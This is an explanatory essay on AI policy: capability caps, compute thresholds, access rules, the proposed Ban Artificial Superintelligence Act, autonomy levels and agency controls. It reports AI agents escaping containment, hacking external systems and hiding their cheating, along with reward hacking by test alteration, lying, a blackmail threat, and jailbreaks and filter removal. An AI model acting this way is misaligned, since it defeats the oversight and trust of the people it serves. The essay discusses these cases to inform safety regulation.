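# Limiting AI capability before alignment is solved, and regulating for malicious users of general-purpose models

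## What can be limited, and what the limits guard against

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task, such as translating a letter, writing software or answering a question about chemistry, whereas older systems did one. Lawmakers, developers and researchers disagree about whether anyone should build more capable or more autonomous models before developers can make them reliably do what people intend. They also disagree about whether the law should plan for malicious users as well as the far larger number who mean no harm. The two questions are linked because their remedies are similar. A ceiling on capability, a rule about who gets access and a filter on dangerous knowledge all withhold something useful from many people to prevent harm by a few, or by the system itself.

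### Models, computation and alignment

Developers build these models by deep learning, starting with a network of simple computing units whose connections have adjustable strengths (the model's parameters, or weights). They feed the network examples, and when its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model a broad base of information. In post-training, developers refine the model, often by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring ones more likely. They then combine it with a chat window, web access and filters to make a system, as ChatGPT does with the model GPT-5. A frontier model is a general-purpose model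 at or near the highest capability so far.

Engineers usually measure the size of a training run by its computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Each token takes two operations per parameter to process, and four more to work out how the parameter should change. A run with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers can estimate this figure before they know what the model will be able to do, which is why some laws use it to decide which models are subject to extra requirements. But it is an imperfect measure of ability, because more of the recent gains have come from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer while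 it answers.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, within ethical bounds. It is a separate problem from ability because nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line. Training favours outputs that score well, which may not be the outputs the developers wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate.

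*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) uses "alignment target" to mean the group whose goals a system should share. That group may be the developers, the users or all of humanity, and these groups can want opposite things.

### Four things a rule can limit

The bluntest limit is a capability cap, which forbids building or running AI systems above a stated level of ability, or above a measurable proxy for it such as training FLOP. Like a speed limiter built into a moped, it applies regardless of who the user is.

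Autonomy is how far a system can choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. An AI assistant that drafts an email for the user to send has less autonomy than one that sends the email itself. Capability and autonomy vary separately. A thermostat runs without anyone's approval but can do almost nothing, while a very capable model that only returns text carries out none of the plans it writes. Much of a system's autonomy comes from the tools and accounts people connect to the model and the actions they authorise, rather than from the model itself.

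Access rules limit who may use a system. Under tiered access, a developer gives stronger or less restricted versions of a model only to users it has vetted. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) suggest customer checks like those banks run, including screening against lists of known scammers and potential terrorists. Such checks can't be enforced on an open-weight model, because the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can run and alter them. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, users could disable the safety filter by removing a few lines of code.

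A rule can also limit what a system knows or will answer. Developers can limit a model's knowledge by removing material from its training data, as OpenAI did when it filtered out violent and sexual images for its image generator DALL-E 2. They can limit its answers through refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests, and through classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous. All these measures are safeguards, and a jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past them.

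Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish removing a capability from suppressing it, and observe that standard post-training mostly suppresses capabilities, so a determined user can still draw them out. Even "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove knowledge, have left traces from which it later re-emerged. Filters can also block harmless requests. Anderljung and Hazell found that DALL-E 2 refused to make a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Better classifiers can fix that sort of mistake, but they cannot stop dual-use knowledge, such as how a virus spreads or where software is weak, from being useful for both legitimate work and attacks.

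Limiting capability can mean two things in this literature. A capability cap limits a system's general level of capability. Siddiqui and colleagues use "capability control" for hard limits on particular abilities, such as giving detailed guidance on making a human pathogen deadlier, which they would rule out in any context. A developer could apply either kind of limit without the other. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, expect the side effects to grow as a restriction moves closer to the core ability. For example, a ban on all text about violence would also stop a model from helping with a crime novel.

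### Three routes to harm

The value of a limit depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the dangers by who, if anyone, has bad intent.

Sometimes nobody intends the harm. A well-meaning user is someone who uses a model without intending harm, whether or not harm results. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent (a system that takes actions towards a goal with little supervision) that runs a power grid. The agent lacks the information that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and causes a power cut. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, to make the most serious accidents of this kind unlikely.

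Misuse is the intentional use of AI to cause harm, such as a hacker using a model to help attack critical infrastructure. Anderljung and Hazell don't count accidents or incompetent use as misuse. They acknowledge that people will disagree about what counts as harmful, and they consider only cases that large parts of society would condemn. How much a model adds to the danger depends on its uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with other available means.

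Harm from misalignment occurs when the system itself acts against what its developers and users intend. Shah and colleagues describe a system that gives confident answers that pass human checks, even though it has the information that they are wrong. They say that such a system causes harm "knowingly", but they use the word broadly. It includes biases instilled by training and cases where nothing is concealed, so their definition doesn't require anything like human malice.

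Real cases can combine these routes. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy its weights out of the developer's computers. Shah and colleagues also recognise structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing any single one would not have prevented the harm.

Solving alignment would not necessarily prevent misuse. A security trainer testing a hospital's staff might give a model the name of a payroll clerk and ask for an email that will get the clerk to open an attachment, but so might a thief. A model that perfectly serves its user's wishes would write an excellent email for either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss a general form of this argument from the philosopher Simon Friederich, that a completely aligned system does, by definition, what its operators want. They respond that the argument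 doesn't hold if the alignment target includes everyone whose interests count morally, because the system would then have nobody left to wrong. This seems conceptually correct but helps less in practice, because the training that makes a model helpful and honest also makes it more useful to someone with bad aims, and anyone who has the weights can retrain the model towards a different target.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the right response to the payroll email depends on who is asking, and the model usually has only the user's word for that. Attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore treat hard limits as a separate goal from alignment, which has to stay sensitive to context.

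Conversely, vetting users would not prevent failures that come from training, even if every user were honest. Researchers once trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fitted its training but was not the one they intended. In a more capable system, the same kind of failure could lead to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for this: sufficient capability, a propensity to use it in ways that undermine human control, and a setting that provides the opportunity. A malicious person could supply the propensity by instructing a system to escape oversight, but flawed training could also produce it. Experts disagree widely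 about how likely any of this is. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem. Models have already behaved in ways nobody intended, though. The same report describes an early version of a leading chatbot that occasionally produced threats, including one to blackmail and hack a user.

### From "stunting" to the pause letter

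The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* includes an influential discussion of limiting what an AI system can do. The title refers to AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. A summary of the relevant chapter on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies divides his methods into those that restrict what a system can do, which he calls capability control, and those that shape what it is motivated to do. Capability control includes "boxing" (cutting off a system's contact with the outside world) and "stunting" (running it on slow hardware, giving it little memory or restricting its data).

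Bostrom saw a dilemma in stunting, because too much of it leaves ordinary software and too little leaves a system able to overcome the handicap. Restricting a system to narrow data might not help either, because a sufficiently intelligent one could infer a great deal about the world from facts about peptide chemistry alone. He also proposed tripwires, such as regular tests that would lead to a shutdown if a system came close to a set level of ability. Present-day capability thresholds follow much the same logic, requiring a developer to add safeguards or stop when tests show that a system has reached a set level. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, raises the lasting objection that these methods only stall, and that a less careful developer can overtake the restrained system with an unrestrained one.

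Concern about criminals and hostile states developed largely apart from concern about alignment. After a workshop in Oxford in 2017, 26 researchers from universities, companies and civil society wrote the first broad survey of the subject, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018). It covers harm that someone intends and leaves unintended harm to AI safety research. It considers attacks on computers, on people and physical systems, and on political life, using only technology that existed or was plausible within five years. Brundage, Avin and colleagues urged researchers to let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on, and suggested exploring central licensing of access to AI, a forerunner of tiered access.

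The two concerns reached a wide public together in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter. The signatories warned of machine-made propaganda and of losing control of civilisation. They called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but the pause did not happen.

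The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence stops before December 2025, put the number of regular users at almost a billion. It reported that most experts thought AI could not carry out independent multi-day projects or do mathematics that needs novel insight. A year later, AI systems can now do such mathematics and have solved famous open problems, and agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The best open-weight models are months behind the frontier. AI also does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. This brings them closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, while alignment methods remain imperfect.

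### Five positions

Supporters of a capability cap would forbid systems above a fixed level until developers have solved alignment. Others would limit autonomy instead, and accept very intelligent systems as long as people keep the power to act on their output. Advocates of a conditional approach would let capability rise only as fast as developers can show each step is safe. People most concerned about misuse want the law to assume that some users are malicious, and to restrict which models developers release, to whom, and with what dangerous knowledge. Their critics want the law to punish harmful conduct, whatever tool the offender used, and to leave general knowledge open.

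## The case for capping AI capability until alignment is solved

Supporters of a capability cap disagree about where to set it and how long to keep it, but most of them rely on some version of this argument:

1. Developers are making AI systems more capable faster than they are learning to align them.
2. Above some level of capability, nobody could undo a failure of alignment.
3. Nobody can say in advance where that level lies.
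4. Developers should therefore stop below it until they have solved alignment.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, is a detailed recent version of the case. They start from the thesis of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. They think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, so they don't ask readers to be certain of that thesis.

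The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had reached a similar conclusion in *Close the Gates* (2024). He wants an indefinite limit on AI that is better than nearly everyone at a wide range of intellectual tasks. He expects such systems to be able to improve themselves, which he thinks would almost inevitably lead to intelligences that people can't control.

### Whether alignment is falling behind

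Scher and colleagues support the first premise mainly with failures on problems they consider far easier than aligning a superintelligence. People still find jailbreaks fairly easily, despite developers' efforts to prevent them. Models also lie to users and "reward hack", which means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend, such as altering the test that checks a program instead of fixing the program. Developers have not been able to train these behaviors away. No one can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, or how it would act in situations unlike its training.

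Events in the summer of 2026 gave the premise more support. In July more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, looking for answers to their assignment. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, the agents tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged in messages to one another that it went against what their supervisors had asked. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had got into the systems of three organisations. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) recounts that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left those models connected to the internet, so human error was part of the cause.

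This is good evidence that developers have not solved alignment. It is weaker evidence that alignment is falling further behind capability, because nobody has a common unit for measuring progress in both. The number of incidents would probably rise even if alignment held steady, because developers now run many more agents with many more tools. Jailbreaks are also partly a security problem, since a model could have exactly the aims its developers wanted and still be jailbroken by a persistent user.

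But the argument only requires alignment to arrive later than dangerous capability, regardless of which advances faster. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes about this in a personal capacity, makes this version of the case. At each stage of AI development, people need enough time to make sure the systems they build next won't destroy humanity. If that work takes three years and competition leaves developers only one, even excellent researchers won't finish it in time.

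Carlsmith thinks AI systems could do much of the alignment research, which he considers important because human researchers are scarce and slow. But automated research takes time too. In his view, people who admit that humanity needs a slowdown to survive in some realistic scenarios, but still reject any slowdown, are accepting that in those scenarios "our plan is to die".

Automating AI research could also shorten the time available. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for this automation fall between 2028 and 2033. They warn that a feedback loop might then produce substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years. They would stop advancing AI capability before systems can automate this research, rather than wait for superintelligence.

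### When a failure would be final

More capable AI could also contribute to wars, engineered diseases and police states, but Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive those. They put a system that could permanently disempower humanity in a separate class. Such a system might kill people deliberately, for example to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing an unrelated goal. Afterwards, nobody would have the power to investigate and change the rules, as survivors do after most disasters.

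Put that way, the second premise is close to true by definition, and the dispute is over how likely such a system is. Scher and colleagues report that many people put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. Most respondents therefore put the chance below 10%, but their estimates could still be higher than any regulator would accept elsewhere. Governments strictly regulate nuclear power, for instance, to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

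The incidents of 2026 can't show whether there is a critical level. People found the breaches and could respond to them, which is what we would expect if no such level exists or if these systems were still below it. A decisive test of the second premise would require the experiment its supporters want to prevent. The case for a cap therefore depends largely on who bears the burden of proof, and Carlsmith would put it on the builders. If a private company's mistake could kill everyone, he thinks it is reasonable to forbid the company from proceeding until a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards.

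### Where the dangerous level lies

For the third premise, Aguirre estimates that matching a human being takes about 10²⁵ FLOP of training computation. This is roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, which performed as well as many people across a wide range of written tasks. He thinks this figure may be the boundary between AI that competes with people and AI that surpasses them.

His second measure is running speed, the number of operations a system carries out per second. Leaked figures for GPT-4 suggested about 560 trillion operations per token, and Aguirre estimates that keeping up with human thought takes around seven tokens a second. Together these give about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, within his range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶. Rough estimates of the human brain's computing capacity fall in the same range. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, a brain would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP over a thirty-year upbringing,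 similar to the amount used to train GPT-4. He presents all these figures as approximate.

Aguirre wants to limit both training computation and running speed because they affect a system differently. More training computation makes it more competent, while faster hardware lets it do the same work in less time. If the law capped only training, a developer could run a model about as able as a good engineer a thousand times faster than a person, finishing a year of work in about nine hours. A cap on speed alone would still let a developer train a slow system that was smarter than any person.

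He also had reasons to think the boundary was near. The computation used in the largest training run had grown by a factor of 100 million in ten years. For each of 15 human abilities, he estimated the chance that AI would reach a high human level by scaling alone, by combining known techniques, or only with new techniques. For planning, his estimates were 30%, 65% and 5%. He thought new techniques were the most likely route only for sentience, which he doubted a very capable system needs.

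His forecast has held up well for reasoning, which makes his proposed limit harder to apply. He wanted developers to stop before they built systems better than the best human experts, but such systems already exist in parts of mathematics. Capping those abilities at his limit would now mean reducing them.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement with a lower limit. It would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Two open-weight models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the agreement would prohibit new runs of that size. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a particularly dangerous system, and give this as their reason for caution. The danger at a given scale also changes as better algorithms and data produce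 more capable models from the same amount of computation, so Scher and colleagues would restrict some AI research as well.

The third premise supports leaving a safety margin but doesn't determine how wide it should be. Developers went past 10²⁵ FLOP without an irreversible disaster, so a cap of 10²⁴ may have been far too strict for the methods of recent years, though it might be too lax for the algorithms of 2040. Supporters of the cap have to accept that the number will need continual revision, as Scher and colleagues do.

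### What a halt would and wouldn't do

Someone could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, because a halt has its own dangers. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed halt would open some routes to authoritarian rule and give up the United States' technological lead. It would also impose costs on industry and financial markets, and inspections might expose secrets. They consider these dangers smaller than those of racing towards superintelligence. The United States and China would have to lead the halt, and it would have to cover every country, because otherwise less cautious developers would carry on.

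Carlsmith worries more about the side effects of restraint. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably restrain AI development a good deal, but he fears that international restraint would concentrate power over AI in few hands or give authoritarian regimes an advantage. Clumsy rules could also provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. If AI progress builds up during a halt, society might have to absorb it all at once afterwards. His priority is "building the brakes", or gaining the ability to slow development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it, and he doesn't support stopping everything now.

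Scher and colleagues also claim that a halt would be effective against misuse. The claim is plausible for attacks that need more capable models than exist now, since nobody would have those models. It is much less plausible for present dangers, because the agreement would let people keep using current AI, and a criminal who has already downloaded an open-weight model would still have it.

Retraining such a model would also take little compute. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training a model of 100 billion parameters on another billion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If inspectors counted only the new run, it would fall far below the level at which monitoring begins. A halt could therefore stop the danger from malicious users from growing with each new generation of models, but other rules would have to address the danger that already exists.

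### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill that would put much of this argument into US law. In the weeks before, Sanders's office had cited the escape of OpenAI's agents and the use of AI to create new viruses in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. It also pointed out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause development if their systems outpaced their safeguards, and said that none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise.

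The bill would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence, which it defines in two ways. The first definition, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, is a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The second is a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, which the sponsors take to include overthrowing the federal government. A system could meet the second definition while being worse than people at most tasks, if it was good enough at the dangerous ones.

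A separate pause would apply to "advanced" AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines, according to Stan, as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. That threshold is ten times the limit Scher and colleagues propose, but it would still cover a new model on the scale of GPT-4. The pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

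The new department would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of any it found. It could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it. Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate, along with the assets and intellectual property involved. The sponsors speak of a "corporate death penalty" and compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban.

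Some employees of leading AI companies support the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that on the current path the most likely outcome was an existential catastrophe. President Trump takes the opposite view and said of superintelligence that week, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the AI safety group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach". The Associated Press said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it has remained in committee. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

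### Whether the ban would cover existing systems

Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), objects that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would prohibit traits found in AI already in use. The first definition, in Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the same day, OpenAI released its model Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term for AI about as capable as a person in all areas. Under that definition, his remark could have come close to admitting that Astra was a prohibited system.

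By 23 September the sponsors had narrowed the definition to AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". This helps, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a domain and how many domains count as "most". A model that proves new theorems but can't reliably run a small shop might or might not meet the definition, depending on which domains a regulator lists.

Another provision makes Schlangen's objection harder to answer. Casar said the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In their announcement, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors say AI models can already create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI.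 Casar says in the same document that the bill would immediately halt the capacity to develop biochemical weapons and the capacity of AI to develop new AI. If the sponsors are right about what current models can do, their bill could ban some of those models.

The sponsors might reply that this is intended. Casar has said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and the department could order a company to remove a dangerous capability instead of withdrawing the whole model. But Siddiqui and colleagues found that standard training mostly suppresses capabilities without removing them, so a company might have to withdraw the model to comply. Stan, unlike Roll Call, describes self-modification as a warning sign for regulators. The bill would avoid most of the problem if every precursor led to closer inspection and none led to an automatic ban.

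A British bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI and introduced by the MP Alex Sobel in September 2026, instead defines superintelligence by what a system could do to the state. A system qualifies if it could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. A model that is brilliant at mathematics but lacks this ability would be legal. This definition fits the purpose of the ban better than a comparison with human intelligence does, but a regulator would have to judge how a system would fare in a conflict with the government, and no ordinary test measures that.

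### The benefits forgone

A cap also delays whatever good the forbidden systems would have done. Carlsmith says that people alive now would wait longer for the benefits of safe superintelligence, and that civilisation would wait longer for its help against other threats to humanity's survival.

Aguirre replies that people can get nearly all the benefits they really want from systems below the cap, built in safer and more transparent ways. He adds that many of the remaining benefits come from technologies that are themselves dangerous, and that humanity could still decide to pursue them later, deliberately and together. The second point seems stronger. Nobody knows which medical problems only superhuman systems could solve, so "nearly all" is unproven.

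Whether a halt would save lives overall depends on its length and on the risk of extinction it removes. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of a little over 8 billion. A 10% chance of killing everyone therefore amounts to about 800 million expected deaths, or 13 years of deaths from every cause. Suppose, very favourably to opponents of a cap, that superintelligence would end all death on the day it arrived. A halt that removed a 10% risk of extinction would still save lives overall, in expectation, if it lasted less than about 13 years. With a 1% risk, the limit would be about 16 months.

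Scher and colleagues expect that a halt could last decades, which would be too long on those assumptions. But if superintelligence prevented only one death in ten, the justifiable wait would rise from 13 years to 130, and it would be much longer if we also counted the future generations that extinction would rule out. A halt that only halved the risk, however, would justify only half the wait. Someone who doubts that a halt would improve alignment should therefore oppose a long one, even if they take the danger seriously.

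### When a cap would end

Supporters of a cap say that it should last until developers have solved alignment, but none of their proposals includes a test for that. Scher and colleagues would wait as long as it takes to solve the critical alignment problems. A public statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, called for a ban until there was "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence would be safe and controllable, along with "strong public buy-in". People could at least recognise such a consensus, but a small group of doubters could delay it for years, or political pressure could create the appearance of one. Aguirre is willing for the cap never to end, and writes that AI that surpasses human experts should be built "not now, perhaps not ever".

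The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill ends once the department has its staff and rules, whatever the state of alignment research. Companies can then apply for charters. An administration could shorten the pause by rushing through weak rules or prolong it by leaving posts empty. The bill's ban on superintelligence has no end date, so even if alignment were completely solved, the ban would stay in force until Congress changed the law.

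It may be impossible to write a good test in advance. Scher and colleagues argue for a cap partly because they expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so advanced that humanity couldn't recover from a failure. If they're right, researchers working below the cap would never encounter those problems, and a method that passed every test they could safely run might still fail above it.

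A regulator could address this problem in two ways. It could require, in addition to test results, that researchers be able to explain why a system chooses as it does and predict how it would act in unfamiliar situations. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can do this with today's models. Researchers could still work towards this standard with weaker systems. Alternatively, the regulator could raise the cap in small steps, so that each new system is only slightly more capable than those researchers have already studied. This fits Carlsmith's picture of development in stages, and he thinks an international regime should probably leave room for both safety research and permission to proceed. The regulator would still have to decide at every step how much to trust evidence from the previous system.

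## The case for limiting autonomy instead of intelligence

A capability cap would rule out the most intelligent systems. Some researchers think this is unnecessary, because intelligence is only one of three properties that together make an AI system hard to control. The others are autonomy and generality, which is the range of tasks a system can do. A robotic lawn mower is highly autonomous, but it isn't intelligent and can only mow. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is extremely good at that one task but takes no actions. A self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be both highly autonomous and highly intelligent. It might still crash, but the risk of it escaping human control would be negligible, because it could only drive.

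If the danger comes from a combination of properties, developers could leave one out and keep most of the benefits. Limiting generality would leave them with specialised tools like AlphaFold. Limiting autonomy would let them keep a system that can reason about medicine, law and engineering, as long as people decide what to do with its answers. For example, a mathematician can use a proof without giving the system that found it any control over the outside world.

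### Where to draw the line

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the model-sharing company Hugging Face made an early case for such a limit in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They distinguish five levels of autonomy by how much of a program's behaviour the model decides. The table applies their levels to an online shop.

| Level | What the model decides | In an online shop |
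|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarises a complaint |
| Router | Which of several prepared paths the program takes | Sends the complaint to refunds or repairs |
| Tool caller | Which functions to run, and with what inputs | Looks up the customer's order |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and when to stop | Checks the order, sends a replacement and closes the case |
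| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes and installs a new refund program |

Mitchell and her colleagues argue that the risks to people grow with each level of autonomy, because people give up another decision they could have checked. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported a large Soviet missile attack and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. They see benefits in partly autonomous systems, but not enough in fully autonomous ones to justify the risks.

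The missile example is a good argument for human checks before irreversible decisions, but a weaker one for drawing the line at self-written code, which coding agents now routinely produce and run. Mitchell and her colleagues mean code that goes beyond limits people set in advance, so whether an agent crosses their line depends on those limits as well as on the model. An agent that only calls tools could kill someone with one wrong input if it is connected to a hospital's drug pumps, while an agent that runs its own code on a sealed computer can do little damage.

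### Limiting permissions

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in the *Loss of Control Playbook* from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, concentrate on these outside limits. They think researchers don't yet understand well enough how a system's capabilities and propensities contribute to loss of control. Developers and governments can already restrict three other things, though:

- The deployment context is the system's intended use and the environment it works in. Stix and colleagues would first ask whether the context is high-stakes, as critical infrastructure, military work and AI research are, and whether a failure could spread to other systems.
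- Affordances are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, such as a connection to a clinic's calendar. For each one, they would ask whether the task requires it and what else it would make possible.
- Permissions are what the system may do with its affordances. An agent that books appointments might have permission to add entries to the calendar but not to delete them.

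Proponents of limiting autonomy would give an AI system only the permissions each task requires, a long-established principle in computer security. They also warn that a future system might manipulate its users into granting it more permissions.

These limits will be hard to maintain. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to put more capable systems into riskier settings with broader permissions. Eventually, they argue, some systems will have enough access to cause a loss of control if something triggers it. They think even solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger, because an ordinary malfunction could still trigger a loss of control. They therefore want monitoring and emergency plans as well as restrictions.

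### What a limit can do about a misaligned agent

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a manager decides how much freedom to give an employee who is better informed but has slightly different aims. Suppose a company lets an AI agent choose its advertising budget. The right budget, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, in millions of dollars. Only the agent can work out θ, but it always prefers to spend b more than θ. The company's loss is the square of the difference between the budget and θ.

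Without a limit, the agent always overspends by b, so the loss is b². With a cap of c, it spends θ + b when that is below the cap, and c otherwise. The expected loss is then:

L(c) = (c − b)b² + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3

The first term covers cases where the agent stays below the cap, and the second covers cases where it hits the cap. The slope of this function is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. This is the best cap for any b up to 1/2, and it gives an expected loss of b² − 4b³/3.

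With b = 0.25, the best cap is $750,000, which cuts the expected loss by a third, from 0.0625 to about 0.042. Removing all discretion and always spending $500,000 would give a loss of about 0.083, worse than with no cap. But the cap should tighten as the agent's aims diverge further from the company's. At b = 0.5, the best cap is $500,000 and the agent always spends exactly that, so the company gains nothing from the agent's better information.

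A limit can therefore reduce the harm from a misaligned agent without changing its aims, and without anyone else needing to know the right answer. But the example is an easy case because it assumes that the company knows the size and direction of the agent's bias, that no mistake is catastrophic, and that the agent can't get around the cap. The last assumption did not hold for the OpenAI agents that escaped containment in 2026, and a more intelligent agent might find more ways around a cap.

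### Ceilings on measured agency

If outside limits can fail, regulators might also want to limit how strongly a system pursues goals in the first place. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring this separately from intelligence. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind ChatGPT.) They divide agency into three dimensions:

- Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across different tasks.
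- Independent operation is how far it proceeds on its own assumptions instead of asking for guidance.
- Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal when obstacles get in the way.

Their method reads and adjusts the numbers a model computes internally. Researchers would give the model multi-step tasks that bring out each dimension, then train probes, simple statistical tools that find patterns in those numbers corresponding to, say, persistence. One probe would measure the level of persistence, and another would supply a direction for shifting the numbers to raise or lower it. The adjustment replaces h, the numbers at some layer of the network, with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. An automatic controller would keep changing α until the measured level matched a target between −1 and 1. Boddy and Joseph call these controls "agency sliders".

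Researchers had already used this technique to read and change a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and social status. Boddy and Joseph expect it to work for agency too, but present this as a hypothesis that needs testing. They prefer it to monitoring an agent's behaviour because a deceptive agent could control its behaviour more easily than its internal state.

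If the measurements worked, regulators could require a test before release and set lower limits for sensitive industries. Insurers could charge more for agents that scored higher. The law could also ban developing or deploying any agent above a hard ceiling, to prevent society-wide disasters.

It isn't obvious which scores a regulator should want, though. Boddy and Joseph suggest that agents in critical infrastructure should have low rigidity and independence but high persistence, for reliability. But a persistent agent might treat a safeguard as another obstacle to get past. Scores measured from the model would also miss the autonomy it gets from its tools and accounts, so a ceiling on scores would have to be combined with limits on permissions. And users of an open-weight model could raise the scores again.

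### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, the world's most-cited computer scientist, wants to build a highly intelligent system with no goals. In June 2025, he announced a non-profit called LawZero to develop the system, which he named Scientist AI. According to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, he said at the time that it was a false choice to claim people need agents to get the benefits of AI.

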